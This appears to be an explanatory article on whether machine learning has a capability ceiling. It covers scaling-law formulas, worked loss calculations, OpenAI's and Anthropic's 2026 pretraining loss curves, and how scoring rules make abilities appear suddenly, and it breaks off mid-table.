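# How Far Machine Learning Can Go: Why the Limit Is Hard to Predict and Why That Worries People

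## What a capability ceiling would be

Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its best-known products, the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have improved quickly for several years. A capability ceiling is the level beyond which a particular model, a training method or machine learning as a whole would stop improving. Nobody knows where that level is for machine learning as a whole. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, includes four OECD scenarios for 2030 that range from stagnation to accelerating progress.

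### How a large model is made

A large model is a neural network, made up of many layers of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a number that sets how strongly one unit acts on the next. These numbers, called parameters or weights, start out random, and a training program adjusts them each time the network makes a mistake.

Companies publish little about how they build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), so a fully documented model makes a better example. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six models along with their data, code and training logs. The largest has 379 billion parameters but uses only about 24 billion at a time, because most of its layers contain 192 alternative blocks and a small router picks eight of them for each piece of text.

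Those pieces of text are tokens, which are words or parts of words that the model reads and predicts as single units. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts the next token over and over. The K2 team fed the network passages of about 8,000 tokens. At every position, the network assigned a probability to each of the roughly 250,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The training program then adjusted the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more likely. Each adjustment, called a step, covered about 34 million tokens. The team ran 450,000 steps, covering 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific writing and text in many languages.

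The score that the training program tries to lower is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Take the negative natural logarithm of that probability, do the same for every other token in the text, and average:

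$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{the tokens before it})$$

A model that gave "chocolate" a probability of 50% would score 0.69 on that token. At 10% it would score 2.3, and at 100% it would score zero. The largest K2 model ended pretraining with a loss of about 0.98, so it typically gave the right token a probability of around 38%. No model could reach zero on ordinary text, because people do not write predictably enough. Researchers use the term "irreducible loss" for the part that would always remain.

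A loss figure also means little unless you know what text it was measured on. Partway through pretraining, the K2 team switched to a different mixture of data, and the loss rose from 0.88 to 1.10. The rise came from measuring the loss on different text, not from an equivalent decline in the model.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training. A common rule of thumb, which manishklach (2026), in *Pretraining Scaling*, sets out, is

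$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to make each prediction and four more to work out the correction. For the largest K2 model, counting only the parameters in use for each token, this gives 6 × 23.6 billion × 15.1 trillion, or about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Model size, data and compute are the main inputs to pretraining, and a scaling law is a fitted formula that relates them to the loss.

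Pretraining produces a base model. It continues text well, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes it as generally unsuited to specific practical uses. Post-training turns it into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks with software tools. In some of this training, the model imitates good examples. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the result, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The K2 team trained five copies of its largest model this way, one each for search, office-type knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while declining to answer when it should. It then merged the five sets of weights into one model, which took a few minutes, and used further examples to fix the remaining weaknesses. All of this took about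 13 days of running time. In Raschka's account, pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets it apply it.

After training, a model's performance still depends on its test-time compute, the computation it uses while answering. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering. The *International AI Safety Report* gives as an example a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "a sugar cube". A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against each line, and settled on the coffee bean.

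Developers also need to test a model on downstream tasks, such as solving a maths problem or repairing a program, because users care about these and loss measures only prediction. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a rule for marking them. The K2 team ran benchmarks throughout development and used the results to change later training. Another measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a researcher at the testing organisation METR, gives a figure of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

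### Four things people call a ceiling

Claims that AI "is hitting a ceiling", or isn't, often talk past each other because the word has at least four meanings:

- **The test ceiling** is the top score of a test. No model can get more than 100%.
- **The method ceiling** is the point at which one way of training, such as pretraining on text, stops producing better models.
- **The input ceiling** is the most that developers can afford or obtain in chips, electricity, data and money.
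- **The learning ceiling** is the limit of what any learning system could do, whatever its design and budget.

A model can reach the ceiling of a test while the method that produced it still has plenty of room to improve. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test, built by Google researchers, of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Those scores are near the test's ceiling, but they don't show that the training method is near its limit, because a test of easy questions can't measure whether the next model will be able to do something harder. Under stricter marking, which required models to be right every time across repeated attempts and close variants of a question, the same five averaged 85.8%, so they had more room to improve even on these questions than the single-try scores suggested.

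Reaching a method ceiling would not necessarily halt AI as a whole, as OpenAI's history shows. In November 2026 its chief scientist published the loss of 13 base models, measured on internal code that the company had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Zvi Mowshowitz (TheZvi, 2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure, although they are almost three years apart. By these numbers, OpenAI's pretraining had roughly stalled as of late 2025, but its models kept improving through post-training and reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a speed-up around the time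 developers began to scale up reinforcement learning and test-time compute, although one of its four measures showed none.

The OpenAI figures may be unreliable because the body of test code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides evidence that does not depend on OpenAI's data. Ivanov compared newer and older models with the same pretraining loss, using 19 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. He measured ability with an index that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall, so progress continued at about half the usual pace (95% interval 35% to 75%). If that held generally, AI progress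 would slow considerably but not halt if pretraining stopped improving. Ivanov is unsure whether it holds for the leading companies' closed models, and his data cover only 18 months, too short to tell how long post-training alone could sustain progress.

The input ceiling depends on how much computing capacity developers can afford. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, considers what it would take to release a model with 100 times the compute of its predecessor every two years. Computing capacity would have to grow tenfold each year, which a researcher quoted in the article calls unrealistic. A release every three years would require about fivefold growth a year, which is still ambitious. Developers also need a large share of their chips to serve the models they already have. A shortage of compute could hold progress back for years even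 if the method itself could still improve a great deal, and cheaper chips or more efficient training would raise the limit.

Very little evidence bears on the learning ceiling. The irreducible loss is such a limit, but only for predicting text. There is no agreed scale for measuring a limit on general ability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this point about each of the usual measures. An index of benchmark scores, for instance, resembles IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The choice of scale can create or remove a plateau. If three successive models score 90%, 99% and 99.9% on a task, a plot of accuracy shows progress nearly stopping, even though each model makes a tenth as many errors as the one before. Anyone who claims that AI is levelling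 off therefore needs to specify the scale and which of the four ceilings they mean.

### Where AI stood in December 2026

By late 2026 AI had done mathematics that specialists had failed to do for generations. Kelly and colleagues list a computer-checkable proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. They also list formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a gold-medal performance at the world finals of the main university programming contest.

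This happened fast. The *International AI Safety Report*, which drew on evidence from before December 2025, listed maths problems that need new insight among the things most experts agreed AI could not do. In June 2026, Howlett reported in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that the best model had solved six or seven of ten research-level problems. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came that November.

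The same generation of models still got some very easy things wrong. One question in *Humanity's First Exam* shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Several companies' models failed both. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than it did with text. Researchers call this mix of strengths and weaknesses "jagged". It is weak evidence for a ceiling, though, because the five best models got every group of questions right under the most lenient marking, and their main problem was consistency. The proofs don't show that there is no ceiling either. A computer can check a proof automatically, which makes mathematics unusually well suited to reinforcement learning, but plenty of other work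 can't be checked this way.

### From inputs to concern

Uncertainty about how far machine learning can go arises at several linked steps. Adding parameters, data and compute lowers a model's loss, and researchers can forecast this step best. Lower loss tends to bring new abilities, but much less predictably. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that while average loss falls along a smooth curve, individual tasks may improve steadily, level off or even get worse as models grow. Abilities then appear in test results only to the extent that the tests can detect them.

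Test results and the products that follow from them attract money. The *International AI Safety Report* puts current investment in AI infrastructure at hundreds of billions of dollars. Developers use that money to buy more inputs and repeat the cycle at a larger scale, but they are no surer than before which abilities the next model will have.

That last fact worries people, including some inside the companies. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), acknowledged that publishing his company's loss figures would show competitors where it stood. He published them anyway because he thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. He also hoped the figures would help with pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up.

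## What scaling laws predict about error, and where they stop

Before a developer commits months of computing to one training run, it can estimate the loss the run will end with. It trains a series of much smaller models, fits a formula to their losses and reads off the value for the large one. The usual formula is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

$N$ is again the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants that researchers fit to the results from small models.

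$E$ is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text. $A/N^a$ is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and $B/D^b$ is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. These last two terms are power laws, so multiplying $N$ or $D$ by ten always shrinks its term by the same factor, whether the model has a million parameters or a trillion. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, which makes it tempting to extend.

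Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) established the approach in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that loss followed power laws in model size, data and compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Their formulas had no minimum loss above zero, but they noted that the curve would have to flatten before reaching zero. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), at the AI company DeepMind, fitted the version with $E$ using more than 400 models, the largest with just over 16 billion parameters.

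Kaplan's group recommended that developers spend most of any extra compute on a bigger model, while Hoffmann's group concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Hoffmann's group tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, using a similar amount of compute. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

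### Putting numbers in

Hoffmann's fitted values are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.28$. For a model of Chinchilla's size,

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.28}} = 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 \approx 1.937$$

The same sum for Gopher gives 1.993. Gopher's size term is smaller, so its higher predicted error comes entirely from its much larger data term.

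Now give Chinchilla ten times the parameters and ten times the text, which takes about a hundred times the compute:

$$L = 1.69 + 0.0382 + 0.0856 \approx 1.814$$

A hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.12. The original loss was only 0.247 above the floor, so this removes about half of the excess. Another hundredfold increase would remove about half of what was left. Halving the size term alone takes 7.7 times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes about 12 times as much text.

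Because the terms are added together, a developer can't fully make up for a shortage of one input with more of the other. By Hoffmann's values, an infinitely large model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens would still have a loss of 1.853, which is worse than the loss of the finite model trained on ten times as much text.

### Why the floor is poorly known

Nobody can observe $E$ directly, since that would take an infinite model. Researchers infer it from how quickly improvements slow down as models grow, and a slightly different fitted curve gives a very different estimate.

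In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the data points from a graph in Hoffmann's paper and refitted the same formula. They found that the published values matched the data badly and that the margins of error were implausibly narrow. Margins that tight would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's group probably did fewer than 500. The refit gave $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $B = 2085.43$, $a = 0.3478$ and $b = 0.3658$.

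| | Hoffmann's values | Besiroglu's refit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, $E$ | 1.6900 | 1.8172 |
| 70 billion parameters: size term | 0.0835 | 0.0815 |
| 1.4 trillion tokens: data term | 0.1632 | 0.0752 |
| **Predicted loss** | **1.937** | **1.974** |
| 700 billion parameters: size term | 0.0382 | 0.0366 |
| 14 trillion tokens: data term | 0.0856 | 0.0324 |
| **Predicted loss** | **1.814** | **1.886** |

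The two predictions for the smaller model differ by 0.037, while the floors differ by 0.127, more than three times as much. Hoffmann's values also give the larger model a loss of 1.814, which is below the refit's floor of 1.817, the limit for a model of any size. So under one fit, a model that a rich company could build would go below the limit estimated by another fit to the same experiments.

The refit is the better of the two because it matches the data and agrees with two other methods that Hoffmann's group used. But it still extrapolates to infinity from models with at most about 16 billion parameters.

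Even a precise value of $E$ would apply only to one kind of text, split into tokens in one way, and to models that can see a given amount of the preceding text. The next word in a novel's last chapter is easier to guess from the whole book so far than from only the last two pages, so a model that can take in more text has a lower minimum error. A different design may therefore reduce error that looked irreducible.

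### A straight line gives no warning of a bend

The formula assumes that the power law continues. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a more flexible version in which the line can change slope. With one bend, and with compute $C$ as the only input, it is

$$L(C) = E + kC^{-s}\left(1 + \left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{1/f}\right)^{-cf}$$

The factor in large brackets is the addition. $C_0$ is the amount of compute at which the slope changes, $c$ is the size of the change, and $f$ is how gradual it is. Caballero's group fitted this form to results from many areas of machine learning, and it extrapolated considerably better than simpler formulas.

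Suppose $c = 0.3$ and $f = 0.25$, which makes a fairly sharp bend. At a tenth of $C_0$, a laboratory would find the part of the loss above the floor lower than the straight line by less than one part in 100,000. Changing only the random starting weights usually changes the loss by more than that, so the laboratory could not detect the bend. At ten times $C_0$, the part of the loss above the floor would be half its value on the line. If $c$ were −0.3 instead, it would be double, and the laboratory would have had just as little warning.

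Gradual bends are easier to detect. With $f = 2$, the loss above the floor would already be 15% off the line at a tenth of $C_0$. But nobody knows in advance whether a bend is coming or how gradual it would be.

More flexible formulas don't solve the problem, because researchers still have to estimate where the bend is, and data from before a sharp bend contain almost no information about it. These formulas can also fail when the training set-up changes. Hu and colleagues used a broken scaling law to predict scores on particular tasks from loss. Its errors were about four times as large on model families with different designs and data as on new runs of familiar models.

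A scaling law is a good guide for a developer who keeps the same recipe and goes somewhat beyond the sizes already tested. A change of recipe, such as better data, a new network design or a more efficient training method, changes the law's constants. Most companies keep changing their recipes, which matters a great deal when interpreting the loss figures that OpenAI published in November 2026.

### Thirteen models on one set of code

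Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor. Prediction and compression are equivalent, because a program that assigns high probability to the token that comes next can store it in fewer bits. He sees progress on compressors as the key to understanding progress in AI.

Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* explains why OpenAI tests its models on its own private code. Models trained on huge amounts of web text have often seen public test questions, or close variants, so a better score may reflect memorization.

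According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on this code and GPT-4 about 0.91. Later models have gone below 0.8, and one reached about 0.76. Letting a model reason at length before answering does not lower the loss.

To turn a loss into a probability, reverse the logarithm:

$$p = e^{-L}$$

This gives $e^{-0.99}$, or 37%, for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4, and 47% for the model at 0.76. These are geometric averages, which are lower than ordinary ones when a model does well on some tokens and badly on others. For example, if a model gave the right token a 90% probability in one place and 10% in the next, the ordinary average would be 50% and the geometric average 30%.

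The gain from 40% to 47% applies to every token, so it compounds. Over a typical stretch of 100 tokens, the model with a loss of 0.76 gives the code that a programmer actually wrote a probability more than three million times as high as GPT-4 does. To compress the code, GPT-4 would need about 1.31 bits per token, and the newer model about 1.10.

All these figures are far below the floor of 1.69 or 1.82 estimated from Hoffmann's data. They are for program code, which is much more predictable than general text and so has a lower floor.

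### How sharp the break is

Cotra and Denain place the break in February 2026 and estimate that loss fell about seven times as fast after it. Their graph includes an unreleased internal model, but they left it out of the fit. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, but less than one year at the later rate of 0.156.

The sevenfold ratio is uncertain because the slope of the earlier line depends on where the fit begins and ends. That line falls by between 0.07 and 0.09 from 2022 to February 2026, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 accounts for about 0.08. Mowshowitz notes that improvement then resumed only with GPT-5.3, so the line's slow, steady decline is an average of one early drop and a long flat stretch.

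METR, which published the analysis, puts the speed-up at roughly four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. Every value in that range is a large acceleration, but each is based on 13 models, and the steeper line depends on fewer than half of a year's releases.

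The horizontal axis is a bigger problem. The graph plots loss against date, but a scaling law relates loss to model size, data and compute. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help distinguish two explanations that look the same when loss is plotted against time. The new models would lie further along the old curve if OpenAI had simply used far more compute, and below it if OpenAI had found better methods.

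### What could have caused it

One possibility is that AI systems have begun to speed up the research that improves pretraining. This is the most worrying explanation, because better models would then help produce still better ones, and the fall in loss could steepen further. There is some circumstantial evidence for it. Tenobrus, a METR employee speaking personally and quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks a very large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from getting more out of each unit of compute. Better research produces that sort of gain, but we can't tell from a loss curve whether the research improved because of AI or because of people.

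gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a reply to METR on the forum LessWrong. By this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem. It could then apply two years of human research at once, on computing capacity it had been unable to use properly. The fall would be steep even if AI had contributed nothing.

The argument relies on timing. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. The bend in METR's graph falls at about the same time. The model that gw takes to be GPT-6.2 Astra or a close relative came five or six months after Spud. Outside estimates say a very large training run takes three to four months, so there was time to increase scale again at least once. gw doesn't claim that this definitely happened, but calls it the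 "null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out.

The explanation seems fair, since it accounts for both the flat stretch and the fall, whereas faster research through AI accounts only for the fall. But the dates are approximate, gw is guessing which base model is which, and a company president's statement about the company's own product is not very strong evidence. Both explanations could also be true. OpenAI's researchers may well have used AI tools while they repaired pretraining, and nobody outside the company can say how much difference those tools made.

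If a backlog explains the faster fall, the loss should fall more slowly again once OpenAI has used its spare compute and applied its stored-up ideas. There is no obvious reason for the decline to slow if AI-run research is the main cause. OpenAI would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months at the later rate, compared with nearly three years at the earlier one. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki thinks a similar rush of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

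### Could the break be an artefact?

Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from the measurement, which could happen in several ways.

Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, are one of them. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz records a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. Suppose GPT-4 processes a file as 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.91 per token, for a total of 910. A new tokenizer cuts the same file into 900 longer tokens. A model that predicts the whole file equally well still has a total loss of 910, but its loss per token is now 1.01, which makes it look considerably worse.

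An error of this kind would make the models from GPT-4o onwards look weaker than they are, so the flat stretch in 2024 and 2025 could hide some progress. The drop in 2026 is much harder to explain this way, unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again around that time, in the opposite direction.

OpenAI admits that its test used only a small amount of code, and this is another possible source of error. Confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. In a test of 1,000 tokens, one token that a model gave a one-in-a-million probability would add 0.014 to the average loss, equal to about eight months of progress at the earlier rate. OpenAI's test is presumably much larger, and all 13 models are tested on the same code, so the effect of an odd passage partly cancels out when they are compared. A small test could easily distort the order of two similar models, but it is less likely to produce a drop of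 0.15.

Another possible problem is the use of code as the test text. Ivanov takes up the objection, which he links to a post by Ord, that developers have been training recent models on more and more code. A model trained on more code will predict code better without necessarily being better at anything else. Ivanov measured his models' loss on collections of web text, code and miscellaneous data, all written after the models' training data ended. The losses on the three collections correlated strongly, and his main result hardly changed whichever one he used, which suggests that code isn't an especially misleading test. But each of his collections combined three datasets, while OpenAI's curve comes from only one, and the correlation between single datasets was not always as strong.

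Another reason for doubt is that the break doesn't appear elsewhere. Techkoll reports that neither METR's own index of capabilities nor Epoch AI's shows a matching change of slope in early 2026, as one might expect if base models had suddenly begun to improve much faster. In a research note of 5 December, METR staff suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long output, for instance by reasoning in steps, and that such gains can raise test scores while base-model loss barely moves. OpenAI's models would then have improved mostly in one of these respects until late 2025 and more in the other afterwards, while their overall rate of improvement stayed fairly steady. The note presents this only as a possible explanation.

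The fall in 2026 is probably real, but its exact steepness is unknown. The flat stretch before it is less certain than the fall.

### Anthropic's curve

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December 2026 in reply to Pachocki, gives a loss curve from a second company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. This curve also falls over time. Jared Kaplan, who was lead author on the 2020 scaling-law paper, is now Anthropic's chief science officer.

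In a comparison METR added to its analysis, which Techkoll summarises, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was rather flat before 2026, while Anthropic's was already falling.

This partly supports gw's explanation. If OpenAI fixed a problem of its own, its curve should bend sharply and a competitor's should not. An industry-wide cause, such as AI speeding up research everywhere, should affect both companies. The milder speed-up at Anthropic suggests that such a cause may have contributed, but bigger budgets would have the same effect. Anthropic's curve is harder to reconcile with the idea that pretraining in general had stopped working by 2025.

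This rough comparison works for the shapes of the two curves but not for their values. A loss of 0.80 at one company and 0.85 at the other would not mean that the first had the better model. The companies use different test texts, and a change of text alone can move the loss, as it did for the K2 team. Tokens may also differ in length. If one model's tokens average four characters and another's three, the same loss per token means that the second model's loss per character is a third higher.

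Researchers can avoid the tokenizer problem by dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes instead of tokens, and Ivanov normalised his figures so that they did not depend on the tokenizer. For the closed models, OpenAI and Anthropic would also have to run the same test on the same text. Neither would want to test on a competitor's private code, and public text may already be in a model's training data. Text written after all the models finished training would work, but each new generation of models would need newer text.

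### A plateau is not a limit

In early 2025 many people thought that pretraining was finished. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were writing AI laws on the assumption that larger pretraining runs would bring more advanced models, just as evidence grew that the method "may be hitting a wall". This described OpenAI well at the time but was a poor forecast, because the loss began to fall quickly again about a year later.

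Raschka's post on OpenAI's figures, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, is right about late 2026. The "still" is more doubtful, because OpenAI's pretraining does seem to have plateaued, or come close, for almost three years before improving again. The method still had plenty of room for improvement, even though progress had stalled at one of the richest laboratories in the world. The next plateau may therefore not mean that the method has reached its limit.

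The steep fall is no better as evidence that the limit is far away. How much room is left depends on the floor, and nobody has published an estimate of the floor for OpenAI's code. A rough calculation gives an idea of how much this matters. In the worked example with Hoffmann's values, a hundred times the compute halved the loss above the floor. Assume that the same holds for OpenAI's code, which is a big assumption, and ask how much more compute it would take to get from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 with no improvement in methods:

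| If the floor is | Loss above the floor goes from | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.71 to 0.56 | about 5 times as much |
| 0.5 | 0.41 to 0.26 | about 20 times as much |
| 0.7 | 0.21 to 0.06 | about 4,000 times as much |

If the floor is 0.2, the fall since GPT-4 is only an early part of the possible reduction in loss. If the floor is 0.7, OpenAI has already achieved most of the possible reduction and can't reach 0.68. Every row uses the same published losses. OpenAI could narrow the range by publishing each model's training compute so that outsiders could fit a curve, though the two fits to Hoffmann's data suggest they would still disagree about the floor. The floor would also only limit how well a model can predict OpenAI's code, which is different from limiting what that model can do.

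## Why falling error does not tell which abilities appear

A model's loss is an average over every token in the test text, and most of those tokens have little to do with any one task. Suppose one token in 10,000 is a digit in the answer to a multiplication problem, and a new model raises its typical probability for those digits from under 1% to 90%. Its loss on them falls from 5 to 0.1, but its loss on the whole text falls by only about 0.0005. At the rate OpenAI's loss was falling before 2026, that is roughly eight days' progress, so nobody could tell from the loss curve that the model had learned to multiply.

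A model may lower its average loss by getting better at predicting licence notices and indentation, which helps with hardly any downstream task. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) add in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that a task may resemble nothing in the pretraining data. A model's error on such a task depends on how well the model generalises, as well as on its average loss.

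In principle, a model's loss need not reflect its abilities at all. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to tokens that do occur, but it could still be extremely capable.

Researchers have to find out by experiment how closely loss tracks ability, and for the models people actually build, the match is usually quite close. Kaplan says that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Raschka finds it fascinating how well loss still tracks the way models seem to perform in practice. Ivanov's formula, which uses only a model's loss and release date, accounts for 90% of the variation in his 19 models' scores on Epoch AI's index. But an index averages many benchmarks, and it is much harder to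 predict whether the next model will be able to do a particular thing.

### Sudden abilities and the scoring rule

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which larger models have and smaller ones lack. On some tests, scores stayed near chance as models grew, then rose once the models passed a certain size. If abilities really appear this way, a developer can't forecast them by testing small models, because the small models all do equally badly.

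A model's size is a poor predictor of when an ability will appear. Du and colleagues point out that LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, with less than a tenth of the parameters and less compute. LLaMA's developers had used more text and filtered it better.

A 2023 paper by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues made a more basic objection, which is that a jump can come from the scoring rule. Many tests give a mark only if the whole answer is right. Take an answer that is 30 tokens long:

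| Chance of getting each token right | Tokens right, on average | Chance that all 30 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 24 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 27 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 28.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 29.7 | 74% |

Going from 0.90 to 0.99, the model gets fewer than three extra tokens right per answer, and its score rises from 4% to 74%. A marker who gave credit for each token would see slow, dull improvement. (These sums assume that mistakes are independent. Real mistakes tend to come together, which makes the jump less steep.)

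The same arithmetic works with loss. If $L$ is the average loss on the tokens of the correct answer and $n$ is the number of tokens, the chance that the model writes the whole answer correctly is

$$Q = e^{-nL}$$

With 30 tokens and a loss of 0.4, the model almost never succeeds. As the loss is repeatedly halved, the success rate rises to 0.25%, then 5%, 22% and 47%, with no unusual change in the loss at any point.

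Small tests hide the early part of the rise. A model with a 0.25% success rate has a 78% chance of getting nothing right on a test of 100 questions, so it would usually look like a model with no ability. On 10,000 questions it would get about 25 right, and a developer could see the rise beginning.

The jump is still real for users, since a program with one wrong token in 30 may not run. But a developer with the right measure could have predicted the jump, and OpenAI did something like this for GPT-4. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) recounts how OpenAI forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from runs with as little as a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI averaged the logarithm of the pass rate, which turns the steep curve above back into a gentle one. The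 average changed smoothly, although models sometimes got worse at individual problems as they grew.

The method needs a test, though. Somebody had to write the programming problems before OpenAI could forecast how well GPT-4 would do on them.

### Some jumps survive a smoother score

Du's group checked whether the scoring rule explains everything. They trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, using the same English and Chinese text, tokenizer and network design, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size and however much text they had seen. Loss therefore seems to be a very good measure of a model's ability, at least among models trained with the same recipe.

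On eight of the benchmarks, scores rose steadily from the start as loss fell. The other four were exam questions and maths word problems, in English and Chinese. No model scored better than chance on these until its loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores began to rise.

Twenty-eight of the smaller models, each trained on no more than 500 billion tokens, scored close to chance on all four. A laboratory with only those 28 models would have seen eight rising lines and four flat ones, with no way of knowing whether the flat ones would ever rise.

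The group then rescored the two exam benchmarks with measures that change gradually. One was the probability the model gave to the right option, which still showed the threshold. The other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. It also improved sharply once the loss fell below 2.2, but it had already improved somewhat at higher losses.

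The earlier improvement does not necessarily mean that the models got better at picking the right answer. On a four-option question, a model that puts 90% on one wrong option and splits the rest evenly has a Brier score of about 1.75. A model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The second model is less overconfident, but it still does not favor the correct option.

So the scoring rule probably explains some sudden abilities and not others. Du and colleagues suspect that performance on four of the tests improved late because those tests are harder than the other eight, but nobody can use that to work out the threshold for a new task. They found theirs by training models past it. Their threshold of 2.2 also depends on the text and tokenizer they used, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's numbers.

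### From a probability to a mark

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked at what happens between a model's probabilities and its mark on a multiple-choice question. There are four steps:

1. The model gives the right option a probability, out of everything it could have written next. The logarithm of this probability is the quantity most like pretraining loss.
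2. The tester converts the logarithm back into an ordinary probability.
3. The tester throws away everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%.
4. The model gets the mark if the right option has the largest share, and nothing otherwise.

The researchers used five families of open models, with up to 13 billion parameters, and twelve well-known benchmarks. For each question, they measured how consistently the result rose with training compute. On the ARC-Challenge benchmark, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first step. The second step doesn't change the order of the models, so the rank correlations stayed the same. After the third step, only about 40% of questions were above 0.75, and the final step weakened the correlation further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

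The third step does so much damage because it brings in the wrong options. Here is an invented question, with three models of increasing size:

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option | 2% | 10% | 40% |
| Most tempting wrong option | 1% | 15% | 10% |
| The other two options together | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| Right option's share after rescaling | 50% | 33% | 73% |
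| Mark | 1 | 0 | 1 |

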